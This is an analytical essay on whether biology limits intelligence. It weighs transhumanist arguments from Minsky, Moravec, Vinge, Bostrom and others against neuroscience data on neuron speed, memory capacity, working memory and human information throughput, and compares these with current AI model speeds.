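# Does biology limit intelligence? The transhumanist case for minds built from technology, and its critics

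## What is the claim that biology limits intelligence?

Transhumanists want to use technology to take people past the limits of the human body and mind. Some of them think the brain itself is the main obstacle. They argue that brains age, signal slowly, learn slowly and store little, and that medicine can stretch those limits only so far. If they are right, an intelligence that keeps improving itself will eventually have to move from living tissue to hardware.

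Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, made nearly all of this argument in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a short article for *Scientific American*. Minsky (1994) predicted that people would learn to replace worn-out body parts, then add to their brains, and eventually replace their brains entirely.

### Minsky's article

Minsky began with the way bodies wear out. He cited an estimate from the pathologist Roy Walford that the average lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75 in Minsky's own day. The longest lives, however, still ended near 115. Minsky thought that curing diseases one at a time would not stop bodies from wearing out, because every cell runs thousands of chemical processes and each of them sometimes goes wrong. The errors take too many forms for any simple repair scheme to catch. To fix damage on a larger scale, a body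 would need something like a catalogue of which cells belong where, and no animal has evolved one. Many computers, by contrast, keep spare copies of their most important programs and routinely check them for damage.

Surgeons can deal with much of this wear by replacing parts. Hearts are pumps and muscles are motors, and Minsky expected substitutes for all of them. But a brain transplant would defeat its own purpose, since the patient would lose the knowledge and ways of thinking that made up their identity. Minsky suspected that even a healthy brain has limits. He saw no sign that people were getting smarter, and questioned whether Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes. The best prodigies, he wrote, learn at most twice as quickly as other people. He attributed this to the slowness of brains. He also thought their memories were small, and estimated that everything a person could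 memorise in a century of study would fit on a compact disc.

He proposed a gradual remedy. Engineers would first attach devices to the brain, perhaps through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins its two halves. Later they would replace the brain's own parts. Each new part would only need to have the same important effects on its neighbours as the old one, because evolved systems tolerate a good deal of variation in their smallest components. Engineers would use nanotechnology to build the parts atom by atom.

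The article's boldest claim is that such a future "cannot be realized through biology". That sentence opens the discussion of lifespan, and the evidence after it is about lifespan. Minsky gave much less evidence that biology limits intelligence. If Einstein was no cleverer than Archimedes, that suggests only that brains changed little in two thousand years, as anyone would expect. It leaves open whether a faster brain or a bigger memory would have made Archimedes a better scientist. Minsky admitted part of this gap, writing that nobody knew what the limits on learning were and that brains might be able to go on learning for several more centuries.

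### The argument in four steps

Taken apart, the reasoning looks like this:

1. Brains have limits of speed, memory, learning and lifespan.
2. Those limits hold intelligence down.
3. Another *substrate*, meaning the physical material that carries out a mind's processing, can carry intelligence with looser limits.
4. So an intelligence that goes on improving itself will move to technology, or ought to.

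Step 1 is a matter of measurement, and discussing it requires a few terms. The brain's signalling cells are called *neurons*, and a person has somewhat fewer than 100 billion of them. Most neurons signal by *spikes*, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre towards other cells. A *synapse* is the junction through which one neuron influences another. A brain has about a hundred trillion synapses, and they are a main site of memory because learning changes them. Psychologists can measure what a person takes in or remembers in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so ten tosses of a fair coin make ten bits. Computer engineers count work in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Because brains and machines often differ by huge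 ratios, writers compare them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, so a difference of three orders of magnitude is a thousandfold.

Step 2 is a claim about causes and is separate from step 1, because a limit can be real and make no difference. A novelist who types slowly, for example, would not write a better book by typing faster. One common argument for step 2 compares species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the research group AI Impacts reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He observed that only minor differences in brain volume and wiring separate humans from other apes, yet the gap in achievement is enormous, so the far greater changes that computer hardware allows should matter even more. But by his own figures, a human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's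 and only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, so a shortage of brain tissue cannot explain why sperm whales have not matched human achievements. Ranking species by brain size therefore does not establish step 2, which needs separate evidence for each limit.

Step 3 contains two claims. The first is that the processing behind intelligence can happen in another material, and the second is that this material has looser limits. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reported in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that participants at a 1992 workshop generally agreed that "minds can exist on nonbiological substrates". The workshop was called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", and Vinge remarked that one could guess the participants' sympathies from the title. They disagreed wildly about how close computer hardware was to matching the brain. A minority put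 the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while another minority conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave machines as much as ten orders of magnitude short.

Step 4 doesn't follow from the first three steps alone, because brains might improve too. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, a close link between person and machine, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Anyone who argues for step 4 has to show that improved brains would still fall behind.

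Step 4 also combines a forecast that intelligence will move to technology with a recommendation that people should bring this about or become machines themselves. Either could be right without the other. Vinge made the forecast but took little comfort in it. He expected competition to force the outcome, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a law against it would only let somebody else get there first. He counted human extinction among the possible results. Minsky made both the forecast and the recommendation. He wrote that robots would inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". When he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that lives were already too long, and he found their resignation worrying.

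### Intelligence and consciousness

Throughout the four steps, "intelligence" means success at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses a similar definition from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, still emphasizes breadth. In the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he says an artificial general intelligence must at least be able to do the cognitive things that people can typically do, so a superb program that only plays Go does not qualify. Asked whether human intelligence is the upper limit of what is possible, he answers "absolutely not".

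Defining intelligence by performance lets brains and machines take the same tests, but it leaves out consciousness, which means there is something it feels like to be the system. A machine might pass every cognitive test and feel nothing. Minsky dismissed this worry. He wrote that philosophers who claim to prove that machines cannot feel or understand always smuggle in "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He held that human thought is flexible because the brain has many ways of representing a problem and switches when one fails, and that anyone who saw a machine do the same would think it conscious. Even if they would, an onlooker's impression is weak evidence about what, if anything, the machine experiences.

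Steps 1 to 3 and the forecast in step 4 don't require settling the dispute, because a machine that designs a better machine has done so whether or not it felt anything. But the dispute matters for the recommendation, because a person deciding whether to replace their neurons with chips has good reason to ask whether anyone will still be there to enjoy the result.

### How the argument grew

The self-improvement in step 4 goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument requires a machine that surpasses human brains, but it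 doesn't require brains to be poor. In a line from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good gave people the advantage in imagination and machines the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did.

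In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. He started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye that detects light, because he considered it the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system. He compared its edge and motion detection with computer-vision programs that do similar work, and estimated that a machine would need a billion computations a second to match it. He then extrapolated to the whole brain and arrived at ten trillion computations a second. Since machine calculation was improving a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected hardware to reach that level in less than fifty years.

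Moravec's own estimates differed by a factor of ten. In June 1993 he assigned his future human-class robots 3 million MIPS (a MIPS is a million instructions a second); by May 1994, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the figure was 30 million. Estimates for *whole-brain emulation*, software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does, are higher still. Sotala cites a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPs a second, whose lower end is about five orders of magnitude above Moravec's ten trillion. These estimates don't strictly compete with Moravec's, since copying a brain in detail should take more computing power than matching what it can do. Even so, with estimates this far apart, step 3 could be dated only loosely.

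Moravec also gave the argument its evolutionary framing, in which intelligent machines would no longer have to wait for human learning or the still slower process of biological evolution. In *Mind Children* (1988), he speculated about replacing every part of a person's body and brain while preserving the person. By 1993 he had proposed a policy under which people who stayed on Earth could perfect their biology within broad human bounds, but anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human being and leave the planet, with a severance payment.

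Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity", a word he traced to a remark by John von Neumann. More usefully, he distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a mind like ours running faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a better kind of mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never reach a human insight, even after living through a thousand years. This is a problem for any version of step 2 that relies on the slowness of neurons, because a faster substrate alone would produce only weak superhumanity.

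The inventor Ray Kurzweil added trend lines to the argument. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he credited the brain with a superb ability to recognise patterns but listed its "severe limitations", chiefly slow circuitry, which limits how quickly it can take in new information. He contrasted these with the power of information technology, which he said was doubling about every year. Moravec had left readers to decide whether the machines would be humanity's successors or humanity transformed. Kurzweil was firm that humans and machines would merge, and that the nonbiological part of human intelligence would grow until it dwarfed the rest.

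### Two inventories of advantages

By the 2010s the case had become a catalogue. Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, surveyed what a *digital mind*, a mind that runs as software, would have over a human one, and sorted the factors into four categories:

- hardware advantages
- self-improvement advantages
- co-operative advantages
- human handicaps, such as biases in reasoning

Bostrom's list, two years later, has ten entries. Five concern hardware:

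- speed of computational elements
- internal communication speed
- number of computational elements
- storage capacity
- reliability, lifespan, sensors and similar matters

The other five concern software:

- editability
- duplicability
- goal coordination
- memory sharing
- new modules, modalities and algorithms

Minsky's complaints about wear, slowness and small memory all belong to the hardware half of the argument. The software half is that nobody can open a brain, edit it, copy it or load another person's skills into it. This would remain true even if the brain were fast, had a large memory and never died. Sotala's human handicaps fit the argument less well, because a bias is part of how a particular mind works and need not come from the material it runs on. An emulated human would start out with the same biases, and Sotala describes such minds trying to edit them out.

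Neither Bostrom nor Sotala claimed that the list settles the matter. Bostrom conceded in 2014 that the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers, and he based his case on hardware's rapid improvement and high ultimate limits. Sotala said it was an open question how far digital minds could realise these advantages. Some of the advantages depend on continued progress in hardware, and nearly all the rest depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. Minds may not be easy to understand or modify if intelligence turns out to be a collection of specialised tricks that no compact theory explains.

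In a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher found Sotala's case for a decisive machine advantage reasonably powerful but saw a gap between it and Good's conclusion. An intelligence explosion requires advantages that let each machine build a more capable successor. Machines could be better than people at many things without having those advantages, so a list of their strengths does not show that they have them.

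## How slow are neurons, and does that slow thought?

A brain's parts are far slower than a computer's. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 spikes a second. A modern processor goes through about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Spikes travel at 120 metres a second or less along *axons*, the fibres that lead from one neuron to others, while computers can signal to one another with light, at 300 million metres a second. Brains evolved slow parts mainly for reasons to do with energy.

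These figures support step 1 of the transhumanist argument, that brains have limits. They don't establish step 2, that these limits restrict intelligence, because a fast component may do very little each time it runs.

### The hundred-step limit

A neuron firing 200 times a second leaves 5 milliseconds between spikes. If each neuron in a chain has to wait for the one before it, about a hundred can fire in half a second. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, used this limit to constrain theories of the mind. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second, so the brain's work on these tasks has to fit into about a hundred sequential steps. The best AI programs of the day needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

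The brain makes up for its slow neurons by doing many things at once. Feldman and colleagues illustrated this with the Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. When it flips, all its corners and edges change apparent depth together in less than a second. They modelled this with a network of 26 simple units and 138 links. Units that fit the same reading of the cube excite each other and suppress those that fit the other reading, so the network settles on one reading without checking the corners in turn. Brains are well suited to this because a neuron can connect to thousands of others. On a conventional chip of the time, one element rarely fed as many as six. Feldman and colleagues knew that electronic switches were a million times faster than neurons, but thought that wiring would be the harder problem for engineers.

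Some problems can't be split up like this. In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, ten searchers are no faster than one. Most real problems are a mixture, and Sotala gives the standard formula for them, Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work can be divided among *n* processors, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 95% of a job can be divided among processors, a thousand of them make it about 19.6 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster, because the other 5% still has to be done in order. Adding neurons to a brain is limited in the same way.

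Bostrom complains that many of the most useful algorithms in computer science can't easily be divided, so brains can't run them quickly. Brains can still run them slowly. Somebody who thinks for an hour has time for about 700,000 steps in sequence, and can write down the intermediate results. The hundred-step limit applies to quick tasks like recognising a face or catching the sense of a sentence. It doesn't stop anyone from proving a theorem, though the proof may take months.

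### Signal speed and the size of a brain

Slow axons also limit how large a brain can be while still working as a single unit. Bostrom asks how big a system could be if any two of its parts had to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. A signal travelling at 120 metres a second covers 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way. The largest such system is a sphere 0.6 metres across, with a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres.

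At the speed of light, the sphere would be 1,500 kilometres across and hold about 1.8 × 10^18 cubic metres. Bostrom's figure for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, roughly the size of a dwarf planet. That corresponds to a signal moving at about 70% of light speed, close to what optical fibre allows. Either way, the electronic system could be eighteen or nineteen orders of magnitude larger.

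A human brain takes up about 0.0013 cubic metres, so on this calculation it could grow more than eightyfold before it missed the 10-millisecond target. But 120 metres a second is the speed of the fastest nerve fibres in the body, and the brain's internal wiring is much slower. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, measured signal speed in the brain in 74 people aged 4 to 51 who had electrodes on the surface of their brains because of epilepsy. The team sent a brief pulse into one spot and timed the peak of the response at another. Adult signals travelled at about 3 to 6 metres a second along the long fibres that join distant regions, but only 2 to 3 metres a second along short fibres between neighbouring folds. The typical adult delay was 20 to 30 milliseconds in both cases.

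Those speeds are probably a little low for the axons themselves, since the delay includes the time the receiving neurons take to respond. *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus*, which reports recordings made during surgery, separates the two by fitting a line to delay against distance. The fit gives a fixed delay of about 8 milliseconds and a speed of 13.2 metres a second, but distance explained only about 5% of the variation in delay, so the speed is very uncertain. Thin axons without fatty insulation are slower still, conducting at about 0.2 metres a second in the mouse, according to *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*.

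At these speeds Bostrom's sphere is much smaller, only 3 centimetres across at 6 metres a second and 6.6 centimetres at 13.2. A human brain is more than twice as long as the larger of these, so its delays already exceed the 10-millisecond target. In half a second a signal can make only about twenty trips between distant regions, which fits Bostrom's remark that the true number of steps may be a few dozen.

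So the transhumanists have understated step 1 on this point. The same study supports step 2 less well. Signals along the long fibres of children aged 6 to 13 moved at 1.5 to 3 metres a second, about half the adult speed, yet children of that age learn well. Children and adults differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much signal speed matters. But it makes it hard to believe that the speed of thought simply rises and falls in proportion to signal speed.

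### From fast parts to fast thought

Minsky inferred fast minds directly from fast parts. He wrote that events in computer chips already happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells, so engineers could design minds that think a million times faster than people. To such a mind, half a minute might seem as long as a year, and an hour as long as a lifetime. His arithmetic is right, since half a minute multiplied by a million is 347 days, and an hour becomes 114 years.

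The inference from slow neurons to slow thought is weak, because a processor does far less work in one cycle than the brain does in one 5-millisecond step. In one cycle, a simple processor might add two numbers. In one step of the brain, any of its hundred trillion synapses might pass on a signal. If the processor handled one synapse per cycle, it would need 50,000 seconds, or nearly 14 hours, to go through them all. That is ten million times slower than the brain, even though the processor's clock is ten million times faster.

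This comparison is deliberately unfavorable to the processor. Most synapses are inactive at any moment, real computers use many processors at once, and a mind designed from scratch needn't imitate synapses. But even today's AI systems, which don't imitate synapses, need an enormous number of operations to produce each piece of output. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about three quarters of an English word each. To choose a token, it runs its input through a large set of stored numbers called parameters. The news article *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token. At one multiplication and one addition per parameter, that is about 98 billion operations per token, or 130 billion per word. A 2-billion-cycle processor doing one operation per cycle would take over a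 minute to write each word, which is slower than a person writing by hand.

The model actually generates 78.1 tokens a second, because specialised chips do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. A machine mind's speed therefore depends on how fast each part runs, how much hardware works at once, and how well the work divides. Amdahl's law applies here too. Sotala pointed out in 2012 that recent gains in computing power had come increasingly from adding processors, and that a future computer might therefore have far more power than a brain without being able to think much faster.

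Minsky's inference works best for whole-brain emulation, since an emulation that runs ten times faster thinks ten times faster. A million-fold speed-up would still be demanding. The computer would have to finish each of the brain's 5-millisecond steps in 5 nanoseconds, which is ten cycles of Bostrom's processor. Multiplying the estimates Sotala cites for an emulation at ordinary speed by a million, it would need between 10^24 and 10^31 FLOPs a second. These requirements don't make the speed-up impossible, but chip speed is only a small part of what it would take.

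### How fast current systems work

Today's AI systems write much faster than people, but nowhere near a million times faster. *GPT-6 Astra*, Artificial Analysis' page of independent measurements of the model OpenAI released in September 2026, gives a speed of 45 to 49 tokens a second, or about 2,000 words a minute. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and type at perhaps 40, so the model writes about 13 times as fast as a person talks and 50 times as fast as a person types. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode that is roughly 2.5 times quicker, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a June ranking of 87 models, the fastest is Mercury 2 at 1,075 tokens a second, about 300 times the speed of speech.

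Reading speeds are harder to compare. A language model can process the words of a document together, while a person has to read them in order. Artificial Analysis gives no reading speed for GPT-6 Astra, but reports that it can take in a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages, in a single request. A person reading 240 words a minute would need around 50 hours for that much text.

Finishing a task takes longer than the writing speed suggests, because these models reason in text before they answer, and a hard problem can take a lot of text. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which control how much of this it does. Artificial Analysis measured each of them on its Intelligence Index, a set of tests covering professional work, coding, science and general knowledge:

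| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 97 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 200 |

Operating a computer through its screen is slower. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and scored 72.6%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. These times come from OpenAI's own simulations. Without human times for the same tasks, neither set of figures gives a ratio of machine speed to human speed. But a system that needs 40 minutes for an office task is plainly not doing a human lifetime's worth of thinking every hour.

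### What more speed would buy

A faster mind can do more thinking each day, even if nothing else about it improves. Sotala notes that a mind 10% faster than a rival with the same skills and resources would gain more than an extra month every year and outcompete that rival, especially when decisions are urgent.

The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain. He writes that it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Both estimates are about right, since a ten-hour book would take 3.6 seconds and a four-hour afternoon would contain four and a half years of continuous thought. His estimate that the emulation could watch a falling teacup for several hours is less accurate, because a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which the emulation would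 experience as an hour and a quarter. At a million times the speed of a brain, he writes, the emulation could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That is fair for work that consists only of thinking. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* summarises an objection from Kevin Kelly, who expects progress to get stuck waiting for slower processes.

Vinge's dog, still without a human insight after a thousand years of fast thinking, suggests that extra time wouldn't produce ideas that a slower mind could never reach. The effort settings of GPT-6 Astra offer a modest test, since for a fixed model, thinking for longer is much like thinking faster against the same deadline. Going from low to maximum effort takes about six times as long and raises the score by 14 points. Nine of those points come from the first step, from low to medium, while the last step doubles the time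 and adds two. This is one model on one set of tests, and index points needn't measure equal amounts of ability, but the pattern is consistent with time helping a good deal at first, until something else becomes the obstacle. Changing the model can do more than adding time. OpenAI has since released a successor, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens.

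A good reply is that a big enough gain in speed would bring within reach results that nobody could otherwise have had. In principle, a person with enough paper and patience can carry out by hand any calculation that a computer can, so a slow mind can get to any answer that a fast one can compute. But working out one token of DeepSeek's output at one operation a second would take about 3,100 years, which in practice is the same as being unable to do it. Still, the person doing the sums wouldn't need to understand them, and somebody would first have had to come up with the procedure. The reply therefore covers only the ability to follow steps, not the separate ability to think of them.

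The dog may also be a poor model for people. Dogs can't write anything down, so a thousand years of a dog's thought leaves nothing for the next thousand to build on. People can keep records, and they got from Greek geometry to quantum mechanics largely because they had more centuries and more people, with brains that Minsky thought were no better than those of Archimedes' day. A single human mind that was sped up a million times and could keep notes would have the centuries too, and might well reach much of what humanity would eventually discover by thought alone. But its speed is no reason to expect it to reach ideas, if any exist, that humans couldn't grasp however long they had.

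## How fast can a person learn, and how much can a person remember?

Minsky's claim that a century of study would fit on a compact disc is based on the work of Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research. He is not Rolf Landauer, the physicist known for a limit on the energy it takes to erase a bit.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much information an adult holds in long-term memory in several ways and got around a billion bits each time. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the main method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted. Often a second group took the same test without having seen the material, to show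 how much people could get right by guessing. Landauer converted the difference between the groups into bits, divided by the time spent studying, and got close to two bits a second, whatever the material.

Twelve hours a day for 100 years is about 1.58 billion seconds. At two bits a second, that is 3.2 billion bits, or about 400 megabytes, so Minsky's "about three billion" is right. His other example is also correct. The complete works of Shakespeare, which he put at 130 million bits, would take a little over four years to memorise at this rate.

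The total is too high because it doesn't account for what people forget after the test. It also leaves out skills. Merkle points out that Landauer never measured how many bits go into learning to ride a bicycle, and thinks the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Later work on pictures gives a similar answer. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* describes how Brady and colleagues applied a model of Landauer's to adults who had looked at thousands of photographs. In the model, memory gives each picture a random label *b* bits long, and mistakes happen only when two pictures share a label. Suppose someone has seen *N* pictures and must say which of two pictures is familiar. The probability that the new picture's label matches an old one is about *N*/2^*b*, and if it does, the person has to guess. With 2,500 pictures and 93% correct answers, *b* is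 about 14 bits, close to the 13.8 that Brady's team reported. The adults had looked at each picture for three seconds, so they kept between four and five bits per second of looking. That is the minimum they needed for their score, and they may have remembered more.

### Room to spare

The brain has space for far more than this. The usual way to estimate its capacity is to multiply the number of synapses by the number of bits each could hold. In 2015, Tom Bartol and colleagues estimated the bits per synapse from a tiny block of rat brain. They looked for places where one nerve fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. The pairs were so alike that the team could distinguish 26 sizes across the whole range, or about 4.7 bits. In 2024, some of the same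 researchers reanalysed the data with a different statistical method and got 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) round this up to 5 bits per synapse and multiply by a hundred trillion synapses. The result is 5 × 10^14 bits, or about 60 terabytes, which they round down to 50. That is about 160,000 times Landauer's lifetime total. A person storing two bits a second for twelve hours a day, with no waste, would need 16 million years to fill the space.

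The two figures measure different things. The synapse count gives the number of bits needed to record any combination of synapse strengths, though most combinations wouldn't make a working brain. Synapses also do the brain's processing, so many of their settings serve seeing, walking and understanding speech, which a test of remembered facts doesn't measure. A synapse can respond only to what happens near it, so it can't use the compact storage schemes that a programmer would choose. The brain may spread each memory over a great many synapses.

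Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has much more hardware than it needs for storage. A smell, a street name or a tune can each bring back the same holiday, and a memory that can be triggered in so many ways presumably needs many connections.

A few biologists doubt that synapses are the main long-term store of memory. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) describes some evidence that is hard to explain if they are. Most of the small spines that carry synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last for decades. Fruit-fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it after metamorphosis, which breaks up the relevant synapses. Cook suggests that neurons keep memories in the machinery that reads their genes, though he labels the idea as speculation.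 If he is right, the 60-terabyte figure is irrelevant, but his argument gives no reason to think that brains are short of space.

People retain very little, but not because their brains lack space. Minsky himself wrote that the synapses should leave plenty of room for a few billion bits, but he still concluded that people would eventually have to increase their brains' capacity. On these figures, extra storage would sit empty unless people could also fill it faster.

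### Holding things in mind

Working memory, the handful of things a person can keep in mind and use at once, is a much tighter limit. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* summarises the standard findings. George Miller's classic estimate was about seven items, whether digits, letters or nonsense syllables, while the limit for objects in view is three or four. Many psychologists now put the general limit at about four or five items, because people can inflate their scores by rehearsing under their breath or grouping items together.

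The limit is hard to express in bits because people group items together. A small child has to remember the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 as four items, but someone who recognises the year the Second World War ended can remember them as one. Psychologists call such a group a chunk. Experts are better partly because their chunks are bigger, so a chess master can take in a position at a glance when a beginner has to memorise it piece by piece.

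Of the limits in this section, working memory is the strongest candidate for a limit on intelligence. People who can hold more in mind tend to do better on tests of reasoning, which makes sense because a puzzle with six interacting conditions is hard for somebody who can keep track of only four. But the correlation doesn't prove that working memory limits reasoning, and training programmes that make people better at the memory tasks they practise have done little for their general reasoning. Writing the conditions down helps, but the reader still has to combine them a few at a time. GPT-6 Astra can work with 1,500 pages in a single request, though it may not use every page well. A person can't consult even one page that way without rereading it.

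### Ten bits a second

Landauer measured what people still knew some time after studying. Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated *throughput*, the rate at which a person can use information while doing something, at about 10 bits a second.

Their method begins with everything a person might do in the next second. If action *a* has probability *p*(*a*), the uncertainty about what will happen is the entropy

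*H*(*A*) = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*).

This number can be made as large as one likes by measuring more finely. A typist might strike a key after 91 milliseconds or 92, and counting those as different actions would add bits that have nothing to do with typing. So Zheng and Meister look only at tasks with a criterion for success, and subtract the variation that doesn't matter:

*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*).

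Here *C* is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty about *A* that remains once the context is known. When a typist copies a manuscript without errors, the manuscript determines every keystroke, so *H*(*A*|*C*) is zero and the throughput is the entropy of the text.

An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist's throughput is about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters, so treating every key as equally likely would greatly overstate their throughput.

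Meister argues, including in an interview with The Transmitter, that slow fingers do not explain the result. He points to tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it blindfolded from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. (The paper's preprint misprints the exponent as 16, but its figure of 65 bits is correct.) In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube, taking in 11.8 bits a second with hardly any finger movement. The solving took a similar amount of time, so neither stage held the other up much.

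A cuber only has to remember the cube for a few seconds. We can use memory contests to check whether a longer delay makes a difference. A deck of 52 cards has about 2^226 possible orders. The 2018 record holder in Speed Cards memorised a deck in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits a second, and recalled it after a five-minute wait. In another event, the record holder studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them, or 4.9 bits a second.

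Zheng and Meister gathered other measurements from nearly a century of research:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lamps | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the hand between targets | 10–12 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
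| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The values range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, so "10 bits a second" is a round number in the middle of a tenfold range. Some of the higher values are probably inflated. The figure for speech, for example, ignores much of the redundancy in language.

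The senses deliver far more. One of the eye's colour-detecting cone cells can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to 10^9 and divide by the typist's 10 bits a second to get a ratio of 10^8, which they call the sifting number and describe as perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. Part of the gap arises because the retina compresses the image before sending it on. The optic nerve has a million fibres, each firing at most about 50 times a second with about two bits per spike, so it carries no more than 100 million bits a second. That is still ten million times the typist's rate.

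A single neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fires a few times a second. At two bits per spike, it transmits roughly 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person does.

### Does the figure survive its critics?

Zheng and Meister anticipated several objections to their claim. Photographic memory would break the limit if anybody had it. In 1970 Charles Stromeyer and Joseph Psotka reported one subject who could memorise an image of 10,000 random dots in two minutes, which is about 80 bits a second. Nobody seems to have reproduced the finding, and people with this ability ought to be winning memory contests. Another apparent exception is an artist who drew a city after a helicopter flight. But if he had drawn 1,000 buildings correctly after 45 minutes, choosing each from 1,000 possible styles, he would have taken in only about 4 bits a second. Finally, people see sharply only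 near the centre of their gaze and can't describe much of the rest of a scene, even though a glance seems to reveal all of it in detail.

The senses might also teach the brain things that people can't report. Zheng and Meister argue that such learning adds little information, citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to lines that covered about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, a change of about 2 bits, or log₂(180/40). This is an odd way to count, because it measures how much the new range narrows down each line the kitten sees. Describing the range itself takes more, perhaps 15 bits to give both ends to the nearest degree, but that is still very little for a kitten to learn while growing up. The example is less convincing as a guide to everything else people pick up without trying, such as the look of a thousand faces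 or the sound of a regional accent.

Critics have a stronger case on movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious work of standing, walking and recovering from a trip, though he called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski argued the point about movement further in a published reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

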